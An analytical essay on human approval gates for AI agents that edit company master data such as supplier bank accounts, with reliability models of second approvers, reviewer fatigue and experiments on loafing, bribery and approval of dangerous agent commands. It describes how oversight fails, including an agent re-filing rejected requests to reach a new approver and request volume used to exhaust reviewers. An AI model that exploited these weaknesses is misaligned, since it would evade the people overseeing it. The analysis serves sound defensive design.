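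Splitting a change across fields is more dangerous, and counting items won't detect it. Suppose a thief sends a forged email in March asking the company to update a supplier's telephone number. The number is not a sensitive field, so the agent's change goes through with a notification. In April, the thief sends a second email announcing a new bank account. The approver calls the number on file to check, and the thief answers and confirms the account. To prevent this, the approver's screen should show the earlier number and when the contact details last changed. The company could also make the telephone number a sensitive field, but more changes would then need approval.

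### Emergencies and silence

Sometimes a change cannot wait for a second person to approve it. For these cases, UT Austin provides a "break-glass" procedure that requires stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards. An agent shouldn't be able to use this procedure, because its purpose is to let an identifiable person take responsibility.

With master data, the exception should cover changes that stop something, such as blocking payments to a suspicious supplier, since a wrong decision usually causes only a delay. A new bank account should go through the full gate even when the supplier insists it's urgent, because a thief has good reason to claim that the old account is frozen and wages are due tomorrow. Even if the claim is true, the company can hold the payment while someone calls to confirm it.

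An approver may also never answer. Under UT Austin's rule, an approver's unavailability never counts as permission. In Cloudflare's examples, the system sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24, while in a separate example the request expires after seven days. With these timings, a request filed at 9 a.m. on Monday would trigger a reminder at 1 p.m., go to a manager on Tuesday morning, and expire the following Monday, three days after Friday's payment run.

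Seven days is therefore too long for this supplier. If the change is genuine, Friday's run will either pay a closed account or, where the software has a payment block like SAP's, pay nothing. The deadline should depend on the next transaction that uses the field, so this change needs a decision by Thursday. The manager also needs to be an eligible approver with time to make the call, or escalation only moves the request to somebody who knows less about it.

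After a rejection or an expired deadline, the agent may file the same request again. Each new request sent to a different approver gives a bad change another chance of being approved. The approval screen should show earlier rejections and their reasons, and the software could require a person to reopen a rejected request.

### What current products offer

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products on the market in April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products paused for human approval while the agent was working. The products were coding tools, agents that operate a computer and general platforms for business agents. A company might build on these, but they are not master data software. The survey describes approval along six dimensions, and the table applies them to a bank account change.

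| Dimension | Common choices in the products | Suitable choice for a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command; sometimes a plan or a file edit | One new account number for one supplier |
| How much one approval covers | One command; sometimes a whole session | One change, once |
| What triggers the request | Every action, a dangerous pattern or leaving a protected area | Any change to the sensitive field |
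| Available answers | Allow or deny, often with "always allow" | Approve, or reject with a reason |
| How the product reduces interruptions | Remembered permissions or automatic approval in a protected area | Fewer sensitive fields and better validation |
| Information on the screen | Often little more than the command | Old and new values, source and payments due |

Products most often reduce interruptions by offering an "always allow" option. In a coding tool, this might let the agent run the same test repeatedly without asking. Applied to changes in a supplier's bank details, the same permission would approve every future account number, including a fraudulent one. Wang and colleagues also found that these permissions tend to accumulate, because most products make it easy to widen an agent's access during a session and hard to narrow it again.

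LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, reject or edit a proposed action. But if an approver corrects two digits of an account number and then approves the request, nobody else has seen the corrected number. In effect she has become the requester, so the edited request should go to another approver.

Products show a detailed comparison of old and new text when they ask a person to approve a file edit, but for single commands, which are far more common, they usually show only the command. A prompt for a change to master data can easily show both the old and new values, since two account numbers, for example, fit on one line.

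The spread of human approval is weak evidence that people are more reliable than automatic checks, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. Companies may also include approval because it is easy to build or because it shifts responsibility to the user. Their survey counted features described in public documentation, so it could not measure how many bad actions the approvers stopped. Wang and colleagues found no product that had fully adopted a system for interrupting people only when the estimated risk was high, though they judged OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor to be close. Anthropic's automatic checker, now the default in Claude Code, is a further step toward such a system.

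OpenAI described three tiers of safeguards for Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025 and replaced later that year with an agent inside ChatGPT. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. The tiers involved only the person who gave the instruction, so they could catch the agent's mistakes but did not provide dual control over that person.

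Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two options for human review. The simpler one asks the user to confirm an action. The other, called return of control, sends the proposed action to the company's own software, where a person can change its details or add information before it runs. This suits an approval gate better because the software can send the proposal to an employee other than the user. The company still has to write the rules about who may approve.

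Master data software is also moving towards agents. In May 2026 Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought in 2025, announced a Data Steward Agent that matches records and resolves quality problems. Salesforce's *Informatica Delivers the Trusted Data Foundation Every AI Agent Needs* (2026) presents it as part of a system that will replace "the slow, manual, human-dependent" way of managing master data. In August, SAPinsider described the agent as working without manual intervention from data teams. Salesforce promises a full history of where each piece of data came from, but describes no approval step. A history helps a company trace a wrong bank account afterwards, although it doesn't prevent a payment to that account.

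Not all of this is available yet. A related Data Quality Agent, which became generally available in spring 2026, turns rules written in ordinary language into working checks that could serve as a gate's validation step. Informatica released its master data Workflow Builder only as a public preview that spring. Salesforce scheduled the Data Steward Agent for the last quarter of the year. *Informatica IDMC Release Insights* (Paramel and Dattatreya, 2026) dates Informatica's main autumn release to 11–24 October but lists no features, so it doesn't show whether the agent was included. Buyers should treat the Data Steward Agent as announced rather than available until Informatica confirms its release.

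Early customers were still experimenting with the new master data agents in May. The restaurant group Yum! Brands had tried them for a few weeks, and its data director expected that getting them into production would take time, according to TechTarget's *Informatica update aims to provide trust foundation for AI*. Informatica's Gaurav Pathak told TechTarget that he envisaged AI doing 90% of data governance and people doing the other 10% by supervising and setting limits, but he did not say whether the human share would include approving a new bank account.

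## Models of two approvers and of an overloaded approver

Neither the software manuals nor the rules give figures for how often approvers miss a bad change, so a company deciding whether to pay for a second approver has to rely on assumptions. Simple models show how much each assumption matters. Most of these models come from engineering and describe engines, reactors and guards rather than people checking account numbers.

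### Two independent approvers

An approver who misses 10% of bad changes lets through 100 out of 1,000. If a second approver also misses 10%, independently of the first, he catches 90 of those 100. The other 10 get past both, a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the same arithmetic for machine parts, where a third independent part reduces the failure rate to one in a thousand. Engineers call this redundancy, which means using more parts than a task needs so that one can fail without stopping it.

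Adding a second approver also stops more good changes. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, a good change has a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of passing both, so together they reject 9.75%.

The second approver's checks also take time. Suppose an agent files 1,000 requests to change bank accounts and 10 of them are bad. The first approver lets one bad change through on average, and adding the second reduces that to 0.1. To prevent those 0.9 frauds, the second approver has to check about 940 requests that the first has already approved, which takes 157 hours at ten minutes per telephone call. If each fraud would cost €60,000, as in the example of the packaging supplier, he saves €54,000, or about €340 an hour. He saves less by checking changes to case quantities. If a mistake costs €500 in freight and a check takes 30 seconds, he saves about €57 an hour, which may be little more than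 his time costs.

### Misses with a common cause

The 1% figure is right only if the two approvers miss different things. If both believe the forged email, they will both approve the thief's account number, and the second approval adds no protection.

Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, describes it as the most basic model of common causes. It separates the failures of individual components from those in which one cause makes every component fail at once. For two approvers, the formula is:

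P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is one approver's miss rate, β is the share of those misses that have a common cause, and P is the share of bad changes that both approvers miss. The term βp covers the changes that both miss because of a common cause. The rest of one approver's miss rate, (1 − β)p, is squared because both approvers have to miss the same change independently.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.05², or 5.25%. Out of 1,000 bad changes, both approvers miss 50 for the same reason and only two or three by coincidence. A third approver would reduce the rate to 5.01%, which hardly justifies another salary. Jones (2025) explains in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that redundancy cannot push the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. Jones, an engineer at NASA, estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth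 of all equipment failures. With β = 0.1, two approvers would miss 1.81% of bad changes, but that value of β seems optimistic for two people reading the same screen.

Nuclear engineers also have a method for human errors, called THERP, from a 1983 handbook. It estimates how likely a person is to fail at one task after failing at the previous one. If k is the error rate for the second task on its own, "high dependence" raises it to (1 + k)/2. If each task has an error rate of 10% on its own, this is 55%, and the chance of failing at both is 5.5%, close to the result for β = 0.5. With "low dependence", the chance of failing at both is 1.45%.

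Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for these levels, although engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They have begun estimating dependence from students operating a simulated reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where "high" is 50%. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and the same student performed both actions. This is weak evidence about two approvers, but it does suggest that a company shouldn't expect one value of β to suit every field.

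Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, offer a better guide to what raises or lowers β. They argue that a slip by an operator who understands the situation doesn't make the next error more likely, whereas a mistaken understanding does. Two approvers who compare 58201946 with 58201947 may well overlook the difference independently, but if both believe the forged email, both will approve the change, so β is close to 1 for that kind of fraud.

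Whaley and Kelly add that a different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee independence, but new information can, provided people don't explain it away. A second approver who telephones the supplier therefore lowers β far more than one who reads the same email in another office a day later. Cutting β from 0.9 to 0.1 would reduce the joint miss rate from 9.01% to 1.81%, even if neither approver became more careful. Two calls still have a common cause of error if the thief has already changed the telephone number on file.

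### When sharing the task reduces effort

The beta-factor formula treats p as fixed, but social loafing may make each approver less careful. If sharing the task raises each approver's miss rate to m, two independent approvers both miss an error with probability m². If m is above about 32% (the square root of 0.1), the pair misses more errors than one approver who works alone and misses 10%.

Carelessness can therefore lower each approver's catch rate from 90% to 68% before two approvers do worse than one working alone. The margin is much smaller when misses also have common causes. With β = 0.5, two approvers do worse than one once each catches less than about 82%.

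Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models why effort might fall. Team members check independently, and each weighs the effort of checking against a punishment that everyone receives if an error gets through. As the team grows, each person relies more on the others, so individual miss rates rise. Whether the larger team performs better depends on how quickly the effort required rises as checking becomes more careful.

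If every halving of an approver's miss rate takes the same extra effort, Cheng's equations show a pair missing exactly as much as one approver working alone. An approver who misses 10% alone misses about 32% in a pair, so the pair still misses 10%. If each further halving takes twice as much effort as the previous one, each member of the pair misses about 22%, and together they miss 4.6%. Approvers slacken less in the second case because the effort they save by slackening further shrinks more quickly.

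This model fits a telephone call to the supplier badly, because an approver cannot make only part of a call. If each approver assumes that the other has called, the company gets two approvals and no independent check.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case that redundancy can reduce safety. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce. He gave three reasons: common-mode errors, which make every component fail; social shirking, his name for social loafing; and overcompensation, or taking more risks because a backup exists.

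Sagan explains common-mode errors with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the engines. If each engine failed on 10% of flights, a far too pessimistic figure chosen to match the approvers above, a plane would crash on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two, and 11.5% with three.

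Sagan's version differs from the beta-factor model, in which an extra component may be useless but never does harm. Where every change needs both approvals, the beta-factor model fits better, because a dishonest second approver can fail to object but can't push a change through alone. Sagan's version fits a company that lets any two people from a pool approve a change and then enlarges the pool. Five eligible clerks form 10 pairs who could collude, and ten clerks form 45.

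Sagan's figures for shirking appear in Bunn (2004), *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. A guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards achieve nothing. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is 84% with two guards, 83% with three, 76% with four and 56% with five. Because two guards do better than one and five do worse, these figures support having a second approver and are a good argument against a fifth.

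The numbers have a weak connection to approvals. According to Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*, they come from research on people who witness a crime. A lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each extra witness makes any individual less likely to call. Unlike a bystander, an approver has an assigned duty and her name in the log. Cymek and colleagues found in an experiment that people also shirk assigned checks, but that doesn't show that 15 points is the right amount.

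Bunn notes that nobody had published data on how strongly such effects reduce guards' performance. When he multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 15 points, the total rose to about 92% at five guards and then declined slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it stayed near 100%. He also suggests that adding guards might make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. An approver under pressure to confirm an "urgent" account change may likewise find it easier to refuse if a colleague also has to agree. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) also thought the earlier article overemphasised redundancy's pitfalls.

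Overcompensation is harder to put into numbers. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both a rubber seal in a rocket booster and its backup. The night before, managers at the booster's manufacturer had favoured a delay until an official reminded them that the second seal would hold if the first one leaked. A company could make a similar mistake by adding a second approver and then letting its agent edit more fields, on the grounds that two people now check everything.

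It is often hard to tell which of Sagan's mechanisms caused a failure. Donald Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that their number made each one less careful. They could also have missed the fault because they all relied on the same drawings, in which case a smaller group would have missed it too.

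Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three mechanisms in a force of guards. Common-mode errors, modelled as infiltrators among the guards, made security rise and then fall before it reached its target. Shirking mostly wasted effort but also made the common-mode problem worse, and overcompensation left the system more exposed to it. The fall in security depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows.

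Common causes and shirking also interact in the simpler formulas. The table applies Sagan's 15-point drop to an approver who misses 10% alone, so each member of a pair misses 25%.

| Assumption about two approvers | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 1% |
| Full effort, half of misses have a common cause | 5.25% |
| Reduced effort, independent misses | 6.25% |
| Reduced effort, half of misses have a common cause | 14.1% |

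With these figures, two approvers do worse than one only when both problems are present. Both may be present when a company asks two people to read the same email.

### An approver with too many requests

Bunn mentions that adding guards can also backfire if a site fills the extra posts by making its existing guards work longer hours. Requiring two approvals from the same staff has a similar effect, because it doubles the number of requests each person reviews.

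Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The load ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Each later request lowers r by two percentage points, to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

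Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files, and labelled 83 of them dangerous. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions scoring below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one exhausts the reviewer with harmless requests.

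With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, or about 47. The best threshold sent only 64% of actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, or about 35, including those that never reached the reviewer. The formula would give 52% for reviewing everything if the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, so the 57% presumably reflects the order in which they appeared.

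Capacity mattered at least as much as the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, slightly better than the best result for a capacity of 25. With the best threshold for a capacity of 50, this fell to 22%.

Turan acknowledges the model's main weakness, which is that its curve is assumed rather than fitted to data about people. The curve's shape largely determines the result. If the capacity were 125 or more, the same formula would favour reviewing everything. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and their performance then declined further. Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer never recovers. If a night's sleep restored full attention, the modelled reviewer could handle 25 requests a day for five days without missing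 anything.

So the model doesn't justify letting 36% of changes to master data through unreviewed, because that share comes from one set of coding actions, one scoring system and one assumed curve. The result also gives all dangerous actions equal weight, although a new bank account deserves attention before almost any other change. Turan's separate calculation shows how much the weights matter. It made the penalty for the worst kind of miss 50 times that for a false alarm and left out fatigue, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was then to review almost everything.

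The model is more useful for comparing ways to use the same staff. Suppose an agent files 60 requests a day and a company has two clerks, each with a capacity of 25. The clerks can split the queue and review 30 each, or both review all 60. The table applies Turan's curve to bad changes spread evenly through the day, first for clerks who catch every bad change when fresh and then for clerks who miss 10% even when fresh. It assumes the clerks' misses have no common cause apart from tiredness.

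| | Split the queue | Both review all, in the same order | Both review all, in different random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh clerk misses nothing | 1% | 9.9% | 4.4% |
| Fresh clerk misses 10% | 10.9% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

If fresh clerks are perfect, a second approval can only do harm, because it tires them without catching anything a rested clerk would have missed. If they miss 10%, the choice between one approval and two is close and depends on the order of work. Two clerks who go down the same list tire at the same point, so the requests at the bottom get two poor checks. When they work in different orders, one clerk may see a request early that the other sees late. Two approvals would be clearly better if staff could handle 60 requests without tiring, and the joint miss rate would then return to 1%.

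If reliability does fall with volume, someone could also exploit the number of requests deliberately, as Turan points out.

### Fields that someone can check against a fact

Turan limits the model to decisions with no settled answer and excludes areas such as banking fraud, where the truth eventually comes out. In those areas, Turan recommends measuring both the person and the software against the truth and using whichever predicts it better. Coding actions, by contrast, have no settled answer. When an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their ratings of the 125 actions agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

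Many of the most important master data fields have a right answer that someone can check, such as whether a supplier owns a particular account, how many bottles are in a case of cleaning fluid, a product's dimensions, a company's registration number or the payment terms in a signed contract. Other fields need judgement, including a customer's credit limit, a supplier's risk rating and the target level of stock. Some involve both. Whether two supplier records describe the same company is a matter of fact, but whether to merge them may depend on how different departments use them.

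Fatigue can matter just as much for factual fields such as the bank account, even though Turan's exclusion, taken literally, would put that field outside the model. The "eventually" in the exclusion can mean the third Friday, after €60,000 has gone. At the moment of approval, the approver still has to call to learn the answer, and she may be less likely to call for the 60th request than for the 5th.

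For a factual field, a company can replace the assumed numbers with its own. It can add test changes with known answers to the queue and measure how often one approver misses an error, how often two miss the same one, and whether the miss rate rises later in the queue. For some fields, software can also look up the answer, for example by comparing a case quantity with the manufacturer's packing data, and its error rate won't rise after 25 requests. It can still be wrong if the packing data are wrong, and an approver who consults the same data will make the same mistake.

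A credit limit has no single correct value to compare an approver's decision with. If one manager would allow a customer €50,000 and another €80,000, both may be reasonable. Later events rarely show which limit was right, since a customer who defaults may still have been a good risk when the limit was set. A company can count how often its approvers disagree about such fields, but it can't calculate a miss rate from that count.

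## Experiments on second checkers and on repeated approval

The formulas for two approvers depend on how much less carefully people check when someone else is also checking, and on how much their attention declines after many requests. Psychologists have measured both in laboratories, mostly with students doing simulated work for about an hour. In several experiments, as in an approver's job, software proposes something and a person decides whether to verify it. None of the experiments used supplier records.

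### Two people watching one machine

In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automatic system diagnosed 144 reaction chambers one after another and announced its next action each time. Participants could let it proceed or open two sets of raw data, such as temperature and pressure, to check the diagnosis. They also had to do mental arithmetic and exchange coolant, so checking took time away from other work. Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner beforehand and believed that both were checking the same chambers and that only the team's result counted.

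People working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). As the session went on, people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more. The two groups reported similar motivation, so asking approvers whether they are still trying hard might not reveal that they are checking less.

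To compare teams with individuals, the experimenters counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it. Teams reached 125.00, which was not significantly more than the 112.28 for people working alone (p = 0.18). If having a partner made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about 18% of such experiments.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. I think their figures fit a milder conclusion equally well.

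On average, a person working alone left 32 diagnoses unchecked and a team of two left 19. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have left about 7, so loafing removed roughly half of the possible gain. The experiment was too small to be conclusive, and the published test appears to count each pair twice, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The automatic system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how many diagnoses people checked, not how many errors they caught.

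Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the automatic system did fail. People who shared the checking and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and teams did no better than individuals. If someone working alone finds 8 failures in 10, each partner would find 6, and two partners working independently would find 8.4 between them, only 0.4 more for twice the labour.

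Another group of partners expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. The approval log in business software may not have the same effect, because if it doesn't show a telephone call, approvers have little reason to expect feedback on that call.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an earlier experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either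 figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same findings in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

Each pair had only one set of controls. The "pilot" pressed every button, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. An approver has more power than that co-pilot if the software requires their confirmation, so the experiment applies better to a colleague who informally checks someone's work than to dual control.

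Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and telling participants that they must verify everything did not significantly reduce errors. Explaining beforehand how people come to rely too much on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help with the unannounced events. A banner asking approvers to check carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

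In a separate experiment with 80 students, Skitka compared people who had the aid with people who had only the gauges. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. But they did better over all 100 events, responding correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for the others. An agent that proposes changes to stock records could likewise reduce errors overall while making people less likely to notice what it has overlooked.

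### One checker after another

In most approval software, the second person reviews a request after the first has finished. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this arrangement with more encouraging results. Participants looked for a letter E among Fs in 320 blurred images designed to imitate breast X-rays. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

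In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector reduced their effort. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Teams found 70.9%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people each found 39.8% independently. Teams also raised more false alarms over the whole set of images (3.0, against 1.6 for people working alone), as expected with a second approval.

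In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but actually came from a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the images and nothing in the last quarter.

| Average per person | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| False alarms over all images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |
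| Targets found out of 9 in the last quarter | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and teams found an average of 6.06 of the nine targets. First inspectors may have been more careful because they knew a colleague would see their marks, although the extra time they spent compared with people working alone was just short of statistically significant.

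Cymek describes other work that is less reassuring. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had other tasks at the same time, second inspectors checked far less when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner. They did not check less when those ratings were hidden. Teams found more defects than individuals in both cases. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one.

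Document checking is the closest of these tasks to reviewing a supplier record, and an office approver usually has other work waiting. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a busy second approver can see that a trusted colleague has already approved the change. Hiding the first decision until the second is complete would cost a company almost nothing. The second check still would not be fully independent, because both approvers would see the account number that the requester proposed. In the image experiments, by contrast, both inspectors started from the image itself.

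A reliable agent may have the same effect as a reliable colleague. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), another study from Cymek's university, looked for social loafing in teams of people and robots. According to Thubron's summary in *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, people put in less effort when they believe a teammate, human or robot, has already done most of the work. If this applies to approvers, they are less likely to catch the change from 12 to 1 when the agent has been right about case quantities for months.

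None of these experiments included a check like the telephone call to the supplier, so their results apply more to fields where the evidence is already on the screen, such as a case quantity beside the manufacturer's packing data.

### Two signatories and a bribe

Unlike a dishonest approver, the checkers in those experiments had no reason to want an error to get through. Other experiments have tested whether a second signature makes bribery harder.

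Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a game for real money. One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could refuse the money, or keep it and then choose whether to return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders represented the public. The instructions didn't mention corruption. Each group played ten rounds together.

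In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto the dishonest choice, as under dual control.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it. If the two had each agreed 25% of the time, independently, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. When the two officials at first disagreed about returning the favour, they ended up returning it in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with shared ones, although the reluctant official could have stopped the deal.

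The messages help explain why. More than half of the 132 statements were about returning or withholding favours to get more money from the briber, while only 12% mentioned the harm to others. Pairs tended to reward large bribes and turn down small ones. Officials working alone accepted bribes about as often as pairs did, but they were more likely to take the money and do nothing in return, which made them less dependable for the briber.

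The result is weaker evidence against dual control than it first appears. The game gave the same people ten chances to build a profitable relationship, which is closer to an employee taking regular kickbacks from a supplier than to a thief needing approval for one false account number. The officials also faced no real risk of dismissal or prison, since the game replaced that risk with a fixed cost of 4 units.

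Results from other versions of the game differ. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women, who were less corrupt in groups. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) required two bribers, rather than two officials, to agree. The requirement made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

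The results may disagree because the two people could talk in the experiments by Schikora and by Bühren and colleagues, but not in the one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. Horten (2018) tested this directly with 177 people at the University of Passau in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

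Chatting made the two officials agree more often but hardly changed how often each one said yes to a bribe, which was 50% of the time without the chat and 52% with it. Without the chat, both said yes to 25% of bribes, exactly what two independent decisions at 50% would produce. With it, both said yes to 41%. In the beta-factor formula, where β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chat raised β from 0 to about 0.76.

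The study is weak evidence about how often people take bribes, because it was a student's seminar paper in which participants received snacks instead of money and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a sheet of paper. But it illustrates collusion clearly. Two signatures offer the most protection when neither person knows what the other will do, which is rarely the case for colleagues who share an office.

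*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that a four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain for the briber. The benefit disappeared when go-betweens knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. In a company, the go-between could be an employee who knows which approvers sign anything. Assigning approvers at random, and not telling the requester who they are, would make that knowledge less useful. When an agent files the request, two employees need to approve it, because otherwise a thief who has deceived the agent has only one person to bribe.

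### One dangerous command among harmless ones

In the largest and best-known test of repeated approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

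The human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, which examines each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Because there were so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The decline from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts is harder to interpret. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not state whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did not, the late group may have contained more people who clicked quickly, since someone who reads every prompt takes longer to reach the fiftieth. Some of the apparent fatigue would then reflect differences between careful and careless testers. The automated reviewer's results stayed flat over the session, which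 makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise.

Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 late in a session. Even if this whole decline in detection is real, fatigue explains only about 12 of the 95 late misses. Shorter queues or more breaks might prevent some of those 12, but would not prevent the other 83.

Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in finding a large gap. It also reports no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, so the 89% alone can't show how useful the automated reviewer would be. The human figure is very low regardless.

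The testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if the test environment had been destroyed, so an accountant might well read the screen more carefully. But a thief's account number is harder to spot than the dangerous commands were, because it looks like any other account number, while anyone who read the commands could see the danger. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to master data, but the experiment shows that requiring a person to click "approve" guarantees very little.

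In the same figures, the automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The commands that got past the software were apparently also hard for people to recognise, so a human approver who reads the same text as an automatic checker may add little. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sensible where they can consult a source the software hasn't used, such as the supplier.

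### Familiar warnings and rare errors

Approvers can get faster without becoming careless. In Cymek's first image experiment, participants spent 8.80 seconds per image in the first quarter of the experiment and 6.91 in the last, but they didn't find significantly fewer targets. They may have become better at the task. If a company's approvers speed up over several months, the company can't tell from the times alone whether they have become more skilled or have stopped checking the changes.

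Research on security warnings points to habituation as a second process besides tiredness. Habituation is a weakening response to something that appears repeatedly, and it can develop even in someone who is wide awake. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones gradually paid less heed to warnings about the permissions the apps requested.

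Partial recovery matters for models of an overloaded approver. A limit of 25 requests a day is based on the assumption that she starts fresh each morning. If some of the decline carries over, the limit will protect her less by Friday than on Monday. The phone experiment is closer to office work than a single laboratory session because it lasted for weeks and people used their own devices. An approval screen for bank details may look even more uniform than those warnings, since the layout stays the same and only the digits change.

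Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. With so few tools to find, they had become used to answering "no" and stopped searching sooner.

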